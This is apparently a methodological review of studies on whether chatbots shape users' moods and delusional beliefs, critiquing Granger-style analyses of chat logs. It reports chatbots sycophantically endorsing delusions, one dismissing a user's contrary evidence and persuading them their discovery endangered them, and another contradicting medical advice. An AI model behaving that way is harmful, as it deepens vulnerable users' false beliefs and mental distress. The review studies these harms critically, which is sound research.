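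They also found that the chatbot's tone predicted the user's happiness after the conversation, even after controlling for the user's own tone. This result has the same weakness, because the chatbot's replies may reflect something about the user's mood that the user's tone scores miss. Asking users to rate their mood after every message would help, but it would interrupt the conversation.

### Happiness after the chat

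Participants rated their own happiness, so errors in tone scores cannot explain those ratings. The ratings were higher after chatting than after journaling (t = 5.32, p < .001), significantly so for nine of the twelve shared topics. The difference was larger for more negative topics. In a model that adjusts for gender, age, education and symptoms of depression, it was almost zero for gratitude, where journalers were happiest, and about 18 points for hurt feelings, where they were least happy.

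Heffner and colleagues also compared what the two groups wrote before the chatbot replied. The chat group's first messages did not differ significantly from the journal entries in length or tone for any topic, and their content was very similar. This makes it less likely that the chat group was more cheerful to begin with, or that people wrote differently because they knew they were talking to an AI.

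But Heffner and colleagues report randomizing only the topics, not who chatted and who journaled. They describe the two groups as separate samples that filled in different questionnaires at the start. The average age was 44.8 in the chat group and 37.2 in the journaling group, a gap of more than five standard errors, which random assignment would almost never produce. The chat group was 43 percent women and the journaling group was 62 percent.

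The comparison is therefore observational. The researchers adjusted for age and gender, but the groups may also have differed in ways they did not measure. Similar first messages offer only some reassurance, because tone is a rough guide to happiness. The researchers also excluded 48 of the 382 people who started in the chat group, some for not completing all three conversations. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to quit, those who remained would look happier than the full group.

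Another problem is that the tasks differed in length. Journalers rated their happiness after thinking about a bad memory for about a minute, but the chat group gave their ratings after about five. If moods recover on their own during those extra minutes, ratings would rise most after the worst topics, as they did here. Five minutes of journaling on a single topic would have been a fairer comparison.

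*Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning In Life* (Schoene, Lyubomirsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, preregistered trial of four chatbots that led people through exercises such as savoring and gratitude. Among 2,936 participants, all four chatbots improved mood compared with a neutral control. The conference program marks the talk as withdrawn.

Even if chatting makes people happier, the chatbot's tone may not be the reason. A question such as "What helped you get through it?" invites a positive answer even when its tone is neutral. In that case, the chatbot would have influenced the user's words, and perhaps their mood, through the subject it raised.

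#### Drifting back to normal

Heffner and colleagues conclude that users gradually adopted the chatbot's positive tone. On negative topics, users' tone rose by 0.94 points per pair of messages. If the chatbot caused this rise, it was steering users toward a cheerfulness that their own messages lacked.

On positive topics, however, the users' tone fell by 0.37 points per pair of messages while the chatbot's stayed level. If users were adopting the tone of the chatbot, which is usually more positive than they are, their tone would not have fallen. Regression to the mean would explain both changes, because the first message answers a question about something very good or very bad and later messages return to a more ordinary tone. The journalers wrote only one entry per topic, so their entries cannot show whether this would have happened without a chatbot.

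*Comparative Analysis of Human vs. AI-powered Support in VRChat Communities on Discord* (2026) found a similar drift among people asking a support bot for help. Their tone moved toward neutral during the conversation, particularly when they had started with strong emotions. The bot's tone was neutral to slightly positive, so it may have calmed them, or they may have calmed down anyway.

### Similar emotions without a direction

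Some studies measure whether two speakers express similar emotions but not who follows whom. Chu and colleagues collected more than 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots, such as Replika, from screenshots that users posted on Reddit. The conversations averaged about five turns.

One of Chu and colleagues' measures, cosine similarity, compares the scores for eight emotions in a user's message with those in the chatbot's reply. It equals 1 if the emotions appear in the same proportions and 0 if the messages have none in common. The average was 0.46, which they reported was significantly above zero. But emotion scores are never negative, so the similarity can't be negative either, and even a little accidental overlap would put the average above zero. The measure also stays the same if the user and the chatbot swap places, so it can't show who leads.

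They also used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of two series to find the closest match between them. The emotions of a user and a chatbot in the same conversation matched better than those of randomly paired speakers (t = 8.47). Random pairs are a much better baseline than zero, but the closer match could still come from the shared topic.

Chu and colleagues predicted the chatbot's emotions from the user's preceding message. All the weights were positive, ranging from 0.07 for surprise to 0.33 for joy. This is evidence that the chatbots responded to users' emotions, but the study did not run the matching regression, predicting the user's emotions from the chatbot's preceding message. In a separate test, the user was the first to express an emotion strongly for seven of the eight emotions. Chu and colleagues suggest that users typically set the tone. However, a screenshot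 may start in the middle of a conversation, after the chatbot has already set the tone, and people tend to post their most sensational exchanges.

When two speakers react to the same thing, researchers can sometimes measure that thing and add it to the model. *Quantification of Interdependent Emotion Dynamics in Online Interactions* (Luo, Sornette and Lera, 2024) does this for live chats on YouTube, where viewers react to both the video and each other. In its model, the rate at which viewers post messages with a given emotion is the sum of a constant, the effect of emotions in the video, and the effect of earlier chat messages, which fades over time. Across 397 videos, other viewers had up to four times as much influence as the video.

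This figure may be too high, because Luo and colleagues measured the video's emotions only from its subtitles. If something on the screen startles two viewers and nobody in the video mentions it, the second viewer's message may count in the model as a reaction to the first viewer's. In a chatbot conversation, whatever else is happening in the user's life is the equivalent of the video, and the log contains only the parts the user mentions.

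### Comparing the two directions

Fundal and Bizzoni studied 87 stories, each written by one person and one of four language models taking turns for ten rounds. They used a regression to test how well the tone of each passage predicted the tone of the next. The user's tone predicted the AI's with a weight of 0.23, and the AI's predicted the user's with a weight of 0.09, a significant difference (p = .010). The regression does not include the writer's own previous tone, so it is not a Granger test. A person who had planned a sad story would write sad passages before and after the AI's, which could produce the weight of 0.09 without any influence from the AI. The tone of a story may also have little to do with the writer's mood.

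An earlier study from the same university, *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction* (Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen, 2025), found no link from the AI's tone to the user's. Museum visitors took turns writing a story with an AI, each continuing from where the last visitor had stopped. Across 3,230 exchanges in 27 stories, the AI's tone followed the visitors', but the visitors' tone was unrelated to that of the AI's previous passage (p = .93). When a second AI played the visitor, there were links in both directions, so the method could detect them. The frequent change of visitors may also have affected the result, because it interrupts any one person's plan for a sad or happy story.

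Fundal and colleagues also describe a "rubber-band effect". They divided each visitor's session into three stages and found that if the gap in tone between human and AI grew from the first stage to the second, it tended to shrink by the third. The slope of the second change against the first was −0.68 for the museum and −0.45 for the simulation. But both changes are calculated using the middle stage, which could explain most of the effect, since three unrelated random numbers would also give a slope of −0.5.

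Kirk and colleagues fitted cross-lagged models to conversations in which 530 people from 52 countries tried out four AI models. They scored sycophancy and relationship-seeking, or treating the other speaker as a friend or social equal. Relationship-seeking is close to warmth, though neither trait is an emotion. The analysis covers conversations of at least three turns with two of the models, and the equation for the AI includes the user message it is answering.

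| Study and measure | AI to user | User to AI | User's own past | AI's own past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heffner and colleagues, tone | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Fundal and Bizzoni, tone | 0.09 | 0.23 | Not included | Not included |
| Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Kirk and colleagues, sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

The weights from AI to user are much smaller in the two newer studies than in Heffner and colleagues' study, and at most about half as large as the weights from user to AI. One possible reason is that Heffner and colleagues used a therapeutic chatbot and emotional topics. Another is that the grader in *PRISM-X* saw the context, which may have reduced errors in the users' scores.

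Seeing the context could also have inflated the weights, if the AI's warmth affected how the grader scored the user. Kirk and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the users, the same grader found no significant link from AI to user for relationship-seeking (−0.02). A grader that always confused the two speakers should have found a positive link there too. For sycophancy, however, the weight was 0.06 with both real and simulated users.

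*PRISM-X* also allows a test that does not depend on lags. Each participant sent the same opening message to all four models, two of which the researchers had trained further on people's preferences. These two scored 0.63 points higher than the others on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking (1 to 10), but the users' own relationship-seeking did not differ significantly between models. With a weight of 0.07, the expected difference in users' scores is about 0.05 points, which the test could easily have missed.

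Users disclosed slightly more about themselves to some models than to others, with average scores from 2.48 to 2.63 (p = .002). This is better evidence of influence than a cross-lagged weight, because the same people talked to every model. But they talked to all four side by side, so one model's replies may have affected what they wrote to another. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning each person a single level of chatbot warmth, as in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025).

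## Belief: the study of delusional conversations

A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite strong evidence against it. Psychiatrists disagree about how much a chatbot contributes when its user develops one. Mehta and colleagues studied the chatbot logs of nineteen people who showed delusional thinking while using chatbots, and found that delusional messages from the chatbots helped predict delusional messages from the users. Some or all of that link could come from how a language model labeled the messages, or from differences between conversations.

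### Two accounts of the same cases

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that users and chatbots amplify each other's beliefs. Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them, so chatbots learn to agree. When a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot's agreement looks like confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider. The user becomes surer and writes with more conviction. Because each reply depends on the whole conversation, the chatbot's next reply becomes more extreme too.

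To illustrate the loop, Dohnány and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play both sides of 300 conversations. Each began with a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch. Another copy of the model rated every message for paranoia. In regressions on the previous message's rating, the chatbot's paranoia predicted the user's with a weight of 0.374, and the user's predicted the chatbot's with a weight of 0.450. But the researchers told the simulated users how paranoid to be and told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. They acknowledge that the simulation reveals little about human thinking and that much of their proposal is speculative.

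*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison with folie à deux because, in the classic cases, a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who is not psychotic, whereas a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. The paper also points out that the diagnoses of most people in the reported cases are unknown.

Mehta and colleagues cite *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) for the rival account, in which the chatbot makes little or no difference, but the case in that paper is more ambiguous. A 26-year-old medical professional, short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants, asked GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned that it could not replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, where she recovered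 on antipsychotic medication. Three months later, after she had stopped the medication, restarted the stimulants and lost sleep again, the delusions returned, this time largely without encouragement from the chatbot.

Pierre and colleagues note that the second episode fits the idea that a chatbot's role might be "more coincidental than causal". But they concluded from the logs before the first episode that the chatbot had helped the delusions form. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, take a similar position. They call the phenomenon a modern form of "familiar psychopathology", since patients have always worked the technology of their day into their delusions, but they add that chatbots, unlike books and films, can converse.

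Other researchers combine the two accounts. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) applies the stress-vulnerability model, in which illness develops when stress acts on an existing weakness. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's flattery and false statements. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) suggests that chatbots, unlike earlier technologies, may help build the delusion.

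A chatbot can also be involved in a case that has an obvious outside cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania came from a substance. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

Most of this debate has gone on without data. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on written scenarios.

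### Nineteen logs

Mehta and colleagues recruited participants through media contacts and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. Ten of the nineteen mostly used GPT-4o, one mostly used GPT-5, and the model is unknown for the other eight. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same people, counts 4,761 conversations. Half of them had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. About half of the participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient.

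The labels cover apparent belief in ideas that are impossible or highly implausible, and exclude jokes, fiction, metaphors and hypotheticals. In the method that Moore and colleagues describe, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, read each message with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well the message fitted the definition. For most of their labels, a score of 7 or more counted as a yes. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 59,822 of their messages (28.6 percent), and users did so in 27,677 of theirs (15.3 percent).

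### A model with fading memory

The model has one equation for each speaker:

User's log-odds = a + b × (chatbot's recent delusions) + c × (user's recent delusions)

Chatbot's log-odds = a′ + b′ × (user's recent delusions) + c′ × (chatbot's recent delusions)

The four weights are the strengths of four pathways. Mehta and colleagues call these pathways reinforcement (the chatbot's effect on the user), mirroring (the user's effect on the chatbot), entrenchment (the user's effect on their own later messages), and self-consistency (the chatbot's effect on its own later messages).

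Each "recent delusions" term is a running total that fades:

zₜ = e^(−λ) × (zₜ₋₁ + uₜ)

Here t counts the messages of the speaker whose message the model is predicting, and uₜ is the number of new delusional messages since that speaker last wrote. For a speaker's own pathway, uₜ is 1 if their previous message endorsed a delusion and 0 otherwise. A higher λ makes the total fade faster. The half-life, the number of turns it takes for the effect to halve, is 0.69 ÷ λ. The four values of λ are the same for everyone, unlike the baselines and strengths.

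To test whether the chatbots' messages mattered, the researchers refitted the model without the chatbot-to-user pathway. This is a Granger test for yes/no labels, with a fading memory in place of a fixed number of lags. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model fits, was −128,698.67 with the pathway and −130,192.91 without it. Twice the difference is 2988.49. The pathway adds three parameters (its average strength, the variation in strength between people, and its decay rate), so anything above 7.8 is significant at the usual threshold.

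Mehta and colleagues concluded that the result supports the hypothesis that "chatbots influence humans in our sample". But the statistic is large partly because the logs are long. Averaged over 180,921 user messages, the chatbot's history improves prediction by about 0.012 bits per message. When 15.3 percent of messages endorse a delusion, the uncertainty about whether any one message does is 0.62 bits, so the chatbot's history removes about 2 percent of it.

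The comparison also doesn't distinguish between the two accounts as their supporters state them, because replies that only reflect a user's delusion can still improve the forecast.

### The effect of one message

Just before the user's next message, a delusional message from the chatbot has faded to e^(−0.86), or 0.42 of its original weight. Multiplying by the strength of 1.25 gives 0.53 log-odds. The same calculation for the other pathways, using the averages across people, gives:

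| Pathway | Strength | Half-life in turns | Next message | Second message | Third message | All later messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 1.6 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 4.0 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 3.0 |

When neither speaker has recently endorsed a delusion, the average user has a 4.8 percent chance of endorsing one in the next message. One delusional message from the chatbot raises this to 7.9 percent. One delusional message from the user raises the chatbot's chance of endorsing a delusion from 7.1 to 21 percent.

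Mehta and colleagues describe the users' influence as strong but short-lived and the chatbots' as longer-lasting. The chatbots' effect is the larger one by the third message, but by then both are tiny, since an increase of 0.09 log-odds raises the odds by only a tenth. Added up over all later messages, the direct effect of a user's delusional message is still almost twice that of a chatbot's.

### Why the averages favor the chatbot

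The researchers also calculated how much each pathway added to the log-odds at every message in the logs. On average, the chatbot-to-user pathway added 0.38 and the user-to-chatbot pathway added 0.24, although the effect of a single message was larger from user to chatbot.

The reason is that the chatbots sent more than twice as many delusional messages as the users. For every user message there were 0.33 delusional chatbot messages, and for every chatbot message there were only 0.13 delusional user messages. Multiplying these rates by the total effect of one message comes close to the reported averages:

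| Pathway | Delusional messages per message predicted | Total effect of one | Product | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 0.13 | 1.6 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to itself | 0.29 | 4.0 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| User to self | 0.15 | 3.0 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The products are approximate because people differ in how strongly they respond, and because a conversation may end before a message has had its full effect. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the first two averages, 0.21 to 0.48 and 0.11 to 0.48, overlap so much that the order of the averages could be reversed in another sample.

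The chatbots' influence on users also tended to stay high for longer. Its level at one user message was still correlated with its level nine user messages later, while the users' influence on chatbots stayed correlated for four chatbot messages. This persistence comes mostly from chatbots that kept sending delusional messages. Users remembering a single reply can't explain it, because the effect of one reply has a half-life of less than one turn.

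### The chatbot's influence on itself

The chatbots' influence on their own later messages had by far the largest average, 1.09. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, this influence had multiplied the odds of endorsing a delusion by more than seven. Users' influence on their own later messages did so for only 2.8 percent of user messages.

If both speakers have endorsed delusions in every message for a long time, the model, with average values, gives a 96 percent chance that the chatbot's next message will do the same and a 72 percent chance that the user's will. If the user then stops for several turns while the chatbot carries on, the chatbot's chance is still 81 percent. When the roles are reversed, the user's chance falls to 51 percent. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push that started it.

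The researchers argue that public discussion has focused too much on sycophancy, which they identify with the two pathways between the speakers. A chatbot reads its own earlier messages before writing the next one, and developers have tried to make models more self-consistent. That becomes a problem once a chatbot has written something delusional. The researchers therefore want safety tests to check whether a chatbot can recover from a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids one.

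A later experiment from largely the same team lets us check part of this explanation. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested other models on 589 stretches of conversation from these logs. At each user message, a model received the real conversation so far, including the original chatbot's replies, and wrote the next reply. No user read the new replies, so the experiment provides evidence only about the chatbots.

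The original replies showed delusional behavior, a category that includes claims of sentience, 86.2 percent of the time. GPT-4o had written most of them, but only 50.3 percent of its new replies showed such behavior. The team had picked these stretches because they were harmful, so new replies from the same model would usually show less of it. GPT-5.4, a newer model, showed it in only 15.6 percent of replies to the same histories. A chatbot can therefore be given a long history of delusional messages attributed to it and still stop producing them. How strongly a chatbot tends to stay consistent with its earlier messages depends on the model, and the estimate of 1.09 describes mostly GPT-4o.

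*DelusionEval* also found that an extra 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points, even after accounting for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. Something else in a long conversation must matter too, perhaps the user's messages. In the model that Mehta and colleagues fitted, the effect of the user's messages on the chatbot fades quickly, so the estimate of the chatbot's influence may include some of the user's.

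### Labels that depend on the other speaker

Suppose a user writes "Yes, exactly, I felt that too." This is small talk after a message about a receipt, but it endorses a delusion if the chatbot has just said that the number 417 is a signal. The labeling program was given the chatbot's message, so it could label the same reply differently in each case. The chatbot's message would then predict the reply's label even if the user agreed with everything out of politeness.

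The program had instructions to judge the message itself and to use earlier messages only to clarify its meaning, but a language model may not follow such instructions perfectly. One delusional chatbot message is estimated to raise the average user's chance of writing a delusional message from 4.8 to 7.9 percent. If the program wrongly labeled an extra 3 in every 100 user messages as delusional because of what the chatbot had just written, it would produce an effect of that size even if the chatbot had no influence on the user.

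The program made many errors. Its precision for user messages was 0.67, meaning that human raters disagreed with a third of its yes labels. At that rate, about 9,100 of the 27,677 yes labels for user messages would be wrong. Its recall was 0.80, so it missed a fifth of the user messages that the raters considered delusional. For chatbot messages, precision was 0.75 and recall was 0.82. Moore and colleagues checked only 20 messages for each label, so if these figures come from that check, they are rough.

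Random errors would also matter, because, as with tone scores, the chatbot's label can stand in for a belief that the user's label missed.

The human check could not detect leakage from one speaker to the other, because the raters saw the same three earlier messages as the program. The chatbot's words could have influenced their judgment in the same way.

The timing of the effects doesn't help either. When the speakers alternate, the three messages before a user's message are the chatbot's last two and the user's last one. The program's input therefore includes a delusional chatbot message when it labels the user's next two messages, and 82 percent of the estimated chatbot-to-user effect falls on those two. The share is 95 percent for the user-to-chatbot effect. Real influence could have the same timing, since people react most to what they have just read. Only about a quarter of each speaker's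 effect on their own later messages falls within the three-message window, so leakage is a weaker explanation for the flywheel.

Labeling every message again without its context would be a useful test, though the program would then mislabel short answers. If the chatbot-to-user effect nearly disappeared, leakage would be a serious possibility. Only the research team could run this test, because they are not releasing the text of the conversations. Mehta and colleagues list as a limitation that the model treats the labels as error-free, but they do not discuss leakage.

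### Conversations that differ from the start

People also use chatbots for ordinary tasks. Suppose one user has some conversations about recipes and computer code and others about a secret discovery. The ordinary conversations hold 60 percent of the messages. Each message has a fixed chance of endorsing a delusion, which depends only on the kind of conversation:

| Conversation | User endorses | Chatbot endorses |
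|---|---|---|
| Recipes and code | 2% | 1% |
| Secret discovery | 35% | 70% |
| All messages together | 15.2% | 28.6% |

The overall rates are almost the same as in the real logs, but in this example neither speaker affects the other. An analyst pools the conversations and looks at every point where the user's last message was not delusional. The user's next message endorses a delusion 34 percent of the time after a delusional chatbot reply and 6 percent of the time after any other reply. The difference is 2.1 log-odds, about four times the effect that Mehta and colleagues found for one chatbot message. As with the gloomy and cheerful users, the reply predicts the user's next message only because it indicates which kind of conversation this is.

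The chatbot would also appear to influence itself. When the user's message is not delusional, the chatbot endorses a delusion in 68 percent of its replies if its previous reply endorsed one, and in 9 percent if it did not.

Mehta and colleagues' model is vulnerable to this problem because it gives each person one baseline for all their conversations. The problem does not arise for the five of nineteen participants who supplied only one conversation, but they account for less than 1 percent of the messages.

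The short half-life is some evidence that fixed differences between conversations don't explain the whole link from chatbot to user. In the invented example, the estimated effect should fade slowly, because a chatbot message from ten turns ago is as good a clue to the kind of conversation as the latest one. In the real logs, the effect halved in less than a turn. Fixed differences are a better explanation for the two self-influence pathways, which fade more slowly.

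But a topic can also change within a conversation, especially one with thousands of messages. If a user and a chatbot discuss a delusion for three turns and then move on to dinner, the labels on their messages will rise and fall together over a few turns. A separate baseline for each conversation would not remove that pattern.

Moore and colleagues describe a concrete cause of such differences. One participant asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted this message into many new conversations. The message could have raised both speakers' labels from the first turn, in which case later messages would predict one another partly because of how the conversation began.

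The exported logs can also leave out causes. Moore and colleagues removed messages that users never saw, such as system instructions, though these could have affected the replies. When a user had asked for a new reply or edited an earlier message, they kept only one version of the conversation. If a user rejected replies until the chatbot agreed with them, the log would show it agreeing at once, even though the agreement was partly the user's choice.

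Mehta and colleagues plan to release the yes/no labels and their analysis code when the paper is published. Other researchers could then refit the model with a baseline for each conversation and see how much of the chatbot-to-user effect remains.

### People who reported harm

Moore and colleagues excluded logs that did not appear to contain delusions, so their sample omits people whose chatbots were just as encouraging but who never became delusional. The effect on those people may be much smaller. Mehta and colleagues say that their findings do not apply to all chatbot users, but that even a very small share of users could be hundreds of thousands of people.

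The results also depend heavily on two participants, whose logs hold 31 percent and 17 percent of the messages, according to the companion paper. The model estimates separate strengths for each person, which limits how much these two affect the average strengths. But it uses the same decay rates for everyone, so the finding that chatbot influence lasts longer could come largely from these two people.

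A yes/no label also groups together all replies that don't endorse a delusion, so a careful correction and an unrelated recipe both count as a no. The estimated effect therefore compares delusional replies with a mixture of all other replies, and a developer can't use it to judge whether correcting the user would help. Mehta and colleagues say that researchers should study refusals and corrections next, and note that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work.

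Mehta and colleagues accept that their method can't rule out hidden causes, but argue that it provides stronger evidence than a correlation that ignores the order of messages. They also call dependence over time a necessary condition for influence, although a chatbot that agreed in every message could influence its user without producing such dependence. On the project's website, they describe the evidence more cautiously than in the paper, as "consistent with feedback loops".

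The summaries by Moore and colleagues suggest that sometimes the user introduced the delusion and sometimes the chatbot did, although the labels can't show which. One user asked the chatbot to disregard reality. Another came to believe they had found a way to see the future after the chatbot explained some physics wrongly. A third user doubted the chatbot's claims and showed it contrary evidence from articles and from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that their discovery had put them in danger.

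## When a log can and cannot show influence

Suppose a Granger test finds that the AI's past scores improve the forecast of the user's later scores. To conclude that the AI influenced the user, an analyst needs five further premises:

1. The AI's message came before the change in the user.
2. No hidden cause affects both speakers' messages.
3. The scores are accurate.
4. The model has the right form and enough lags.
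5. The same rules govern the conversation from start to finish.

### The five premises

A chat log records the order of the messages, but a user may change their mind before they say so. The 417 user might decide on Monday that the number is a signal, hint at it that evening, and state it openly on Tuesday, after the AI has suggested it. A rater who also scores hints would date the change more accurately. The order of messages does rule out the possibility that Tuesday's message caused Monday's reply.

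*One Thing Leads to Another* (2026) defines causal sufficiency as the condition that no unobserved process causes two of the variables in the model. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll, both randomly assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the chatbot down and the troll provokes it, so how rude it becomes depends on the user's personality, which also affects the user's later opinions.

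Some hidden variables are not a problem. If a reply changes the user's mood and the mood changes the next message, the unrecorded mood is part of the reply's influence, not a rival explanation. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) distinguishes such hidden mediators from hidden confounders.

Discarding cases where two series predict each other gives partial protection against hidden causes. *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) suggests this rule because, when one series predicts another but not the reverse, a hidden cause can produce the pattern only if it reaches the predicted series later than the predicting one. The rule would discard almost every chatbot log, because a chatbot nearly always responds to its user.

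When a user's mood is scored inaccurately, the AI's reply can contain information about the mood that the score missed, which can make the AI appear to have influence it lacks. An analyst who knows the size of the scoring error can correct for it. In the earlier example of a hidden mood, the AI's reply got a weight of 0.42 even though it had no influence. Correcting for the true error variance of 0.5 in the user's scores reduces that weight to zero, but assuming a variance of 0.3 reduces it only to 0.29.

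A model can also include too few lags, or assume a linear response when the user reacts only to strong statements. The analyst can try more flexible models and check their forecasts on conversations not used to fit them. This guards against models that describe the data poorly, but a model can forecast very well without describing any influence.

The last premise requires the rules to stay constant, though the scores can drift. *One Thing Leads to Another* gives the example of a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Its variance grows over time, yet the rule never changes. A user's belief can likewise drift upward under constant rules, although the drift makes the usual p-values unreliable. The premise fails if the developer updates the model halfway through the log or the user comes to trust the AI more. An analyst who knows when the change happened can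 fit the two parts separately, but trust usually grows without a clear date.

Inferring from a null result that the chatbot had no influence requires another assumption, called faithfulness. Under this assumption, if two variables are statistically independent after controlling for certain others, those others also separate them in the causal graph. *Causal Discovery in Financial Markets* (2023) lists three ways faithfulness can fail: exclusive-or rules, variables that are exact functions of others, and causal paths that cancel out. A chatbot could easily produce the last two.

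### Four deceptive cases

#### An AI that says it first

Suppose a user hints in each message at a thought that they will state openly in the next one. The AI picks up the hint and states the thought first. Let Z be the thought, with a variance of 1 and no connection between one turn and the next:

Uₜ₊₁ = Zₜ

Aₜ = Zₜ + error with a variance of 0.25

The user's past scores have no predictive value, but adding the AI's reply to the prediction reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.2. With 40 messages to predict, F would be about 150, and the transfer entropy from AI to user is 1.16 bits. Neither measure shows an effect in the opposite direction, because the score of the user's message does not reflect the new thought. The AI therefore appears to lead the user, even though the user would have written the same messages without it.

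The rule about one-way links doesn't remove this false positive either, because the thought appears in the AI's score one turn before it appears in the user's. Semantic transfer entropy might avoid the error because it takes into account the user's own words, including the hints. But the small language model that estimates it may miss hints that a larger chatbot noticed and stated outright.

#### An AI that never changes its view

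Suppose an AI endorses an idea at strength 8 in every reply, and the user's belief moves a fifth of the way toward the AI's each turn:

Uₜ₊₁ = 0.8Uₜ + 0.2Aₜ

A user who starts at 2 goes to 3.2, then 4.2, then 4.9, and eventually approaches 8. With an AI that always wrote at strength 2, the user would have stayed at 2. The AI's long-run influence is therefore 6 points, but the formula Uₜ₊₁ = 1.6 + 0.8Uₜ predicts every score perfectly from the user's own past. The AI's effect is included in the constant, 1.6, so the transfer entropy is zero and a Granger test cannot estimate a weight for the AI.

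Fresh and Shin call the missing condition positivity, which requires each reply of interest to have some chance of occurring after a given conversation history. If an AI never disagrees with the user after a certain history, the log contains no evidence about how disagreement would have affected the user at that point.

#### An AI that offsets every mood

Now suppose 80 percent of a user's mood carries over to the next message, and the AI's tone adds to it directly. The AI always replies with just enough cheer or calm to cancel what would have carried over:

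Uₜ₊₁ = 0.8Uₜ + Aₜ + random change

Aₜ = −0.8Uₜ

The two effects cancel, so each mood is gone by the next message and the user's scores stay level apart from random variation. The AI's tone is uncorrelated with the user's next mood, and it adds nothing to the forecast because it is an exact function of the user's last score. The tests would wrongly suggest that the AI responds perfectly to its user but has no effect on them. Without the AI, the variance of the user's mood would be 2.8 times as large, and a bad mood would last for several messages.

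A thermostat that works well hides the furnace's effect in the same way, because it keeps the room temperature the same however hard the furnace runs.

#### An AI that mirrors its user

An AI that closely mirrors its user's tone leaves little variation to study. Suppose the user's tone has a standard deviation of 1, and the AI's tone is 0.8 times the user's plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance of the AI's tone is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Only the 0.04 is independent of the user's latest message, so the variance of the estimated effect is 0.68 ÷ 0.04 = 17 times what it would be if the AI's tone varied independently of the user's.

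If each point of AI tone raises the user's next score by 0.3, and the unpredictable part of that score has a standard deviation of 0.8, then 100 turn pairs with an AI that mirrors the user's tone give a standard error of 0.40, which is too large to distinguish the effect from noise. With an AI whose tone is independent of the user's, the standard error would be 0.10, and the same effect would be clearly significant. Reaching that precision with the mirroring AI would take 1,700 turn pairs.

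Even this holds only if the noise is real variation in what the AI wrote. If it is a rater's error, the user never saw it, and no amount of data will reveal the effect.

### What a chatbot cannot see

People talking to each other often know things that a transcript leaves out. They may hear a tremor in the other person's voice or have been at the same funeral. A text chatbot has only its context, the text it receives before it replies. This includes the conversation, the operator's hidden instructions (the system prompt), and any stored notes about the user (memory).

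The context fixes the model's probabilities for the next token. A random number then determines which of the likely tokens comes next, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. For a fixed model version and settings, the reply is A = g(C, S), where C is the context and S is the set of random numbers.

The user's hidden mood can affect the context C, because it affects what the user writes, but it cannot affect the sampling randomness S. Once an analyst holds the full context fixed, the remaining differences between replies are therefore independent of the user's mood, plans and personality. If two users have exactly the same context and the model happens to send them different replies, any difference in what they write next, averaged over many such cases, is the influence of one reply compared with the other.

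Fresh and Shin call this condition sequential history ignorability. They doubt that it usually holds, because a person's hidden traits affect both the conversation and the outcome. But in their own account, those traits affect the AI's next message only through the conversation history, so holding the complete history fixed blocks that path. Their doubt is justified when the analyst has only part of the history or a summary of it.

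Long contexts almost never repeat, so an analyst can't wait for two identical ones. Grouping them by the chance that the model would endorse the user's idea solves this problem. In an invented log with 2,000 turn pairs, the AI has no influence:

| Chance of an endorsing reply | Users who got one | Users who got another reply | Users who endorse the idea next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 100 | 80% after either kind of reply |
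| 10% | 100 | 900 | 20% after either kind of reply |

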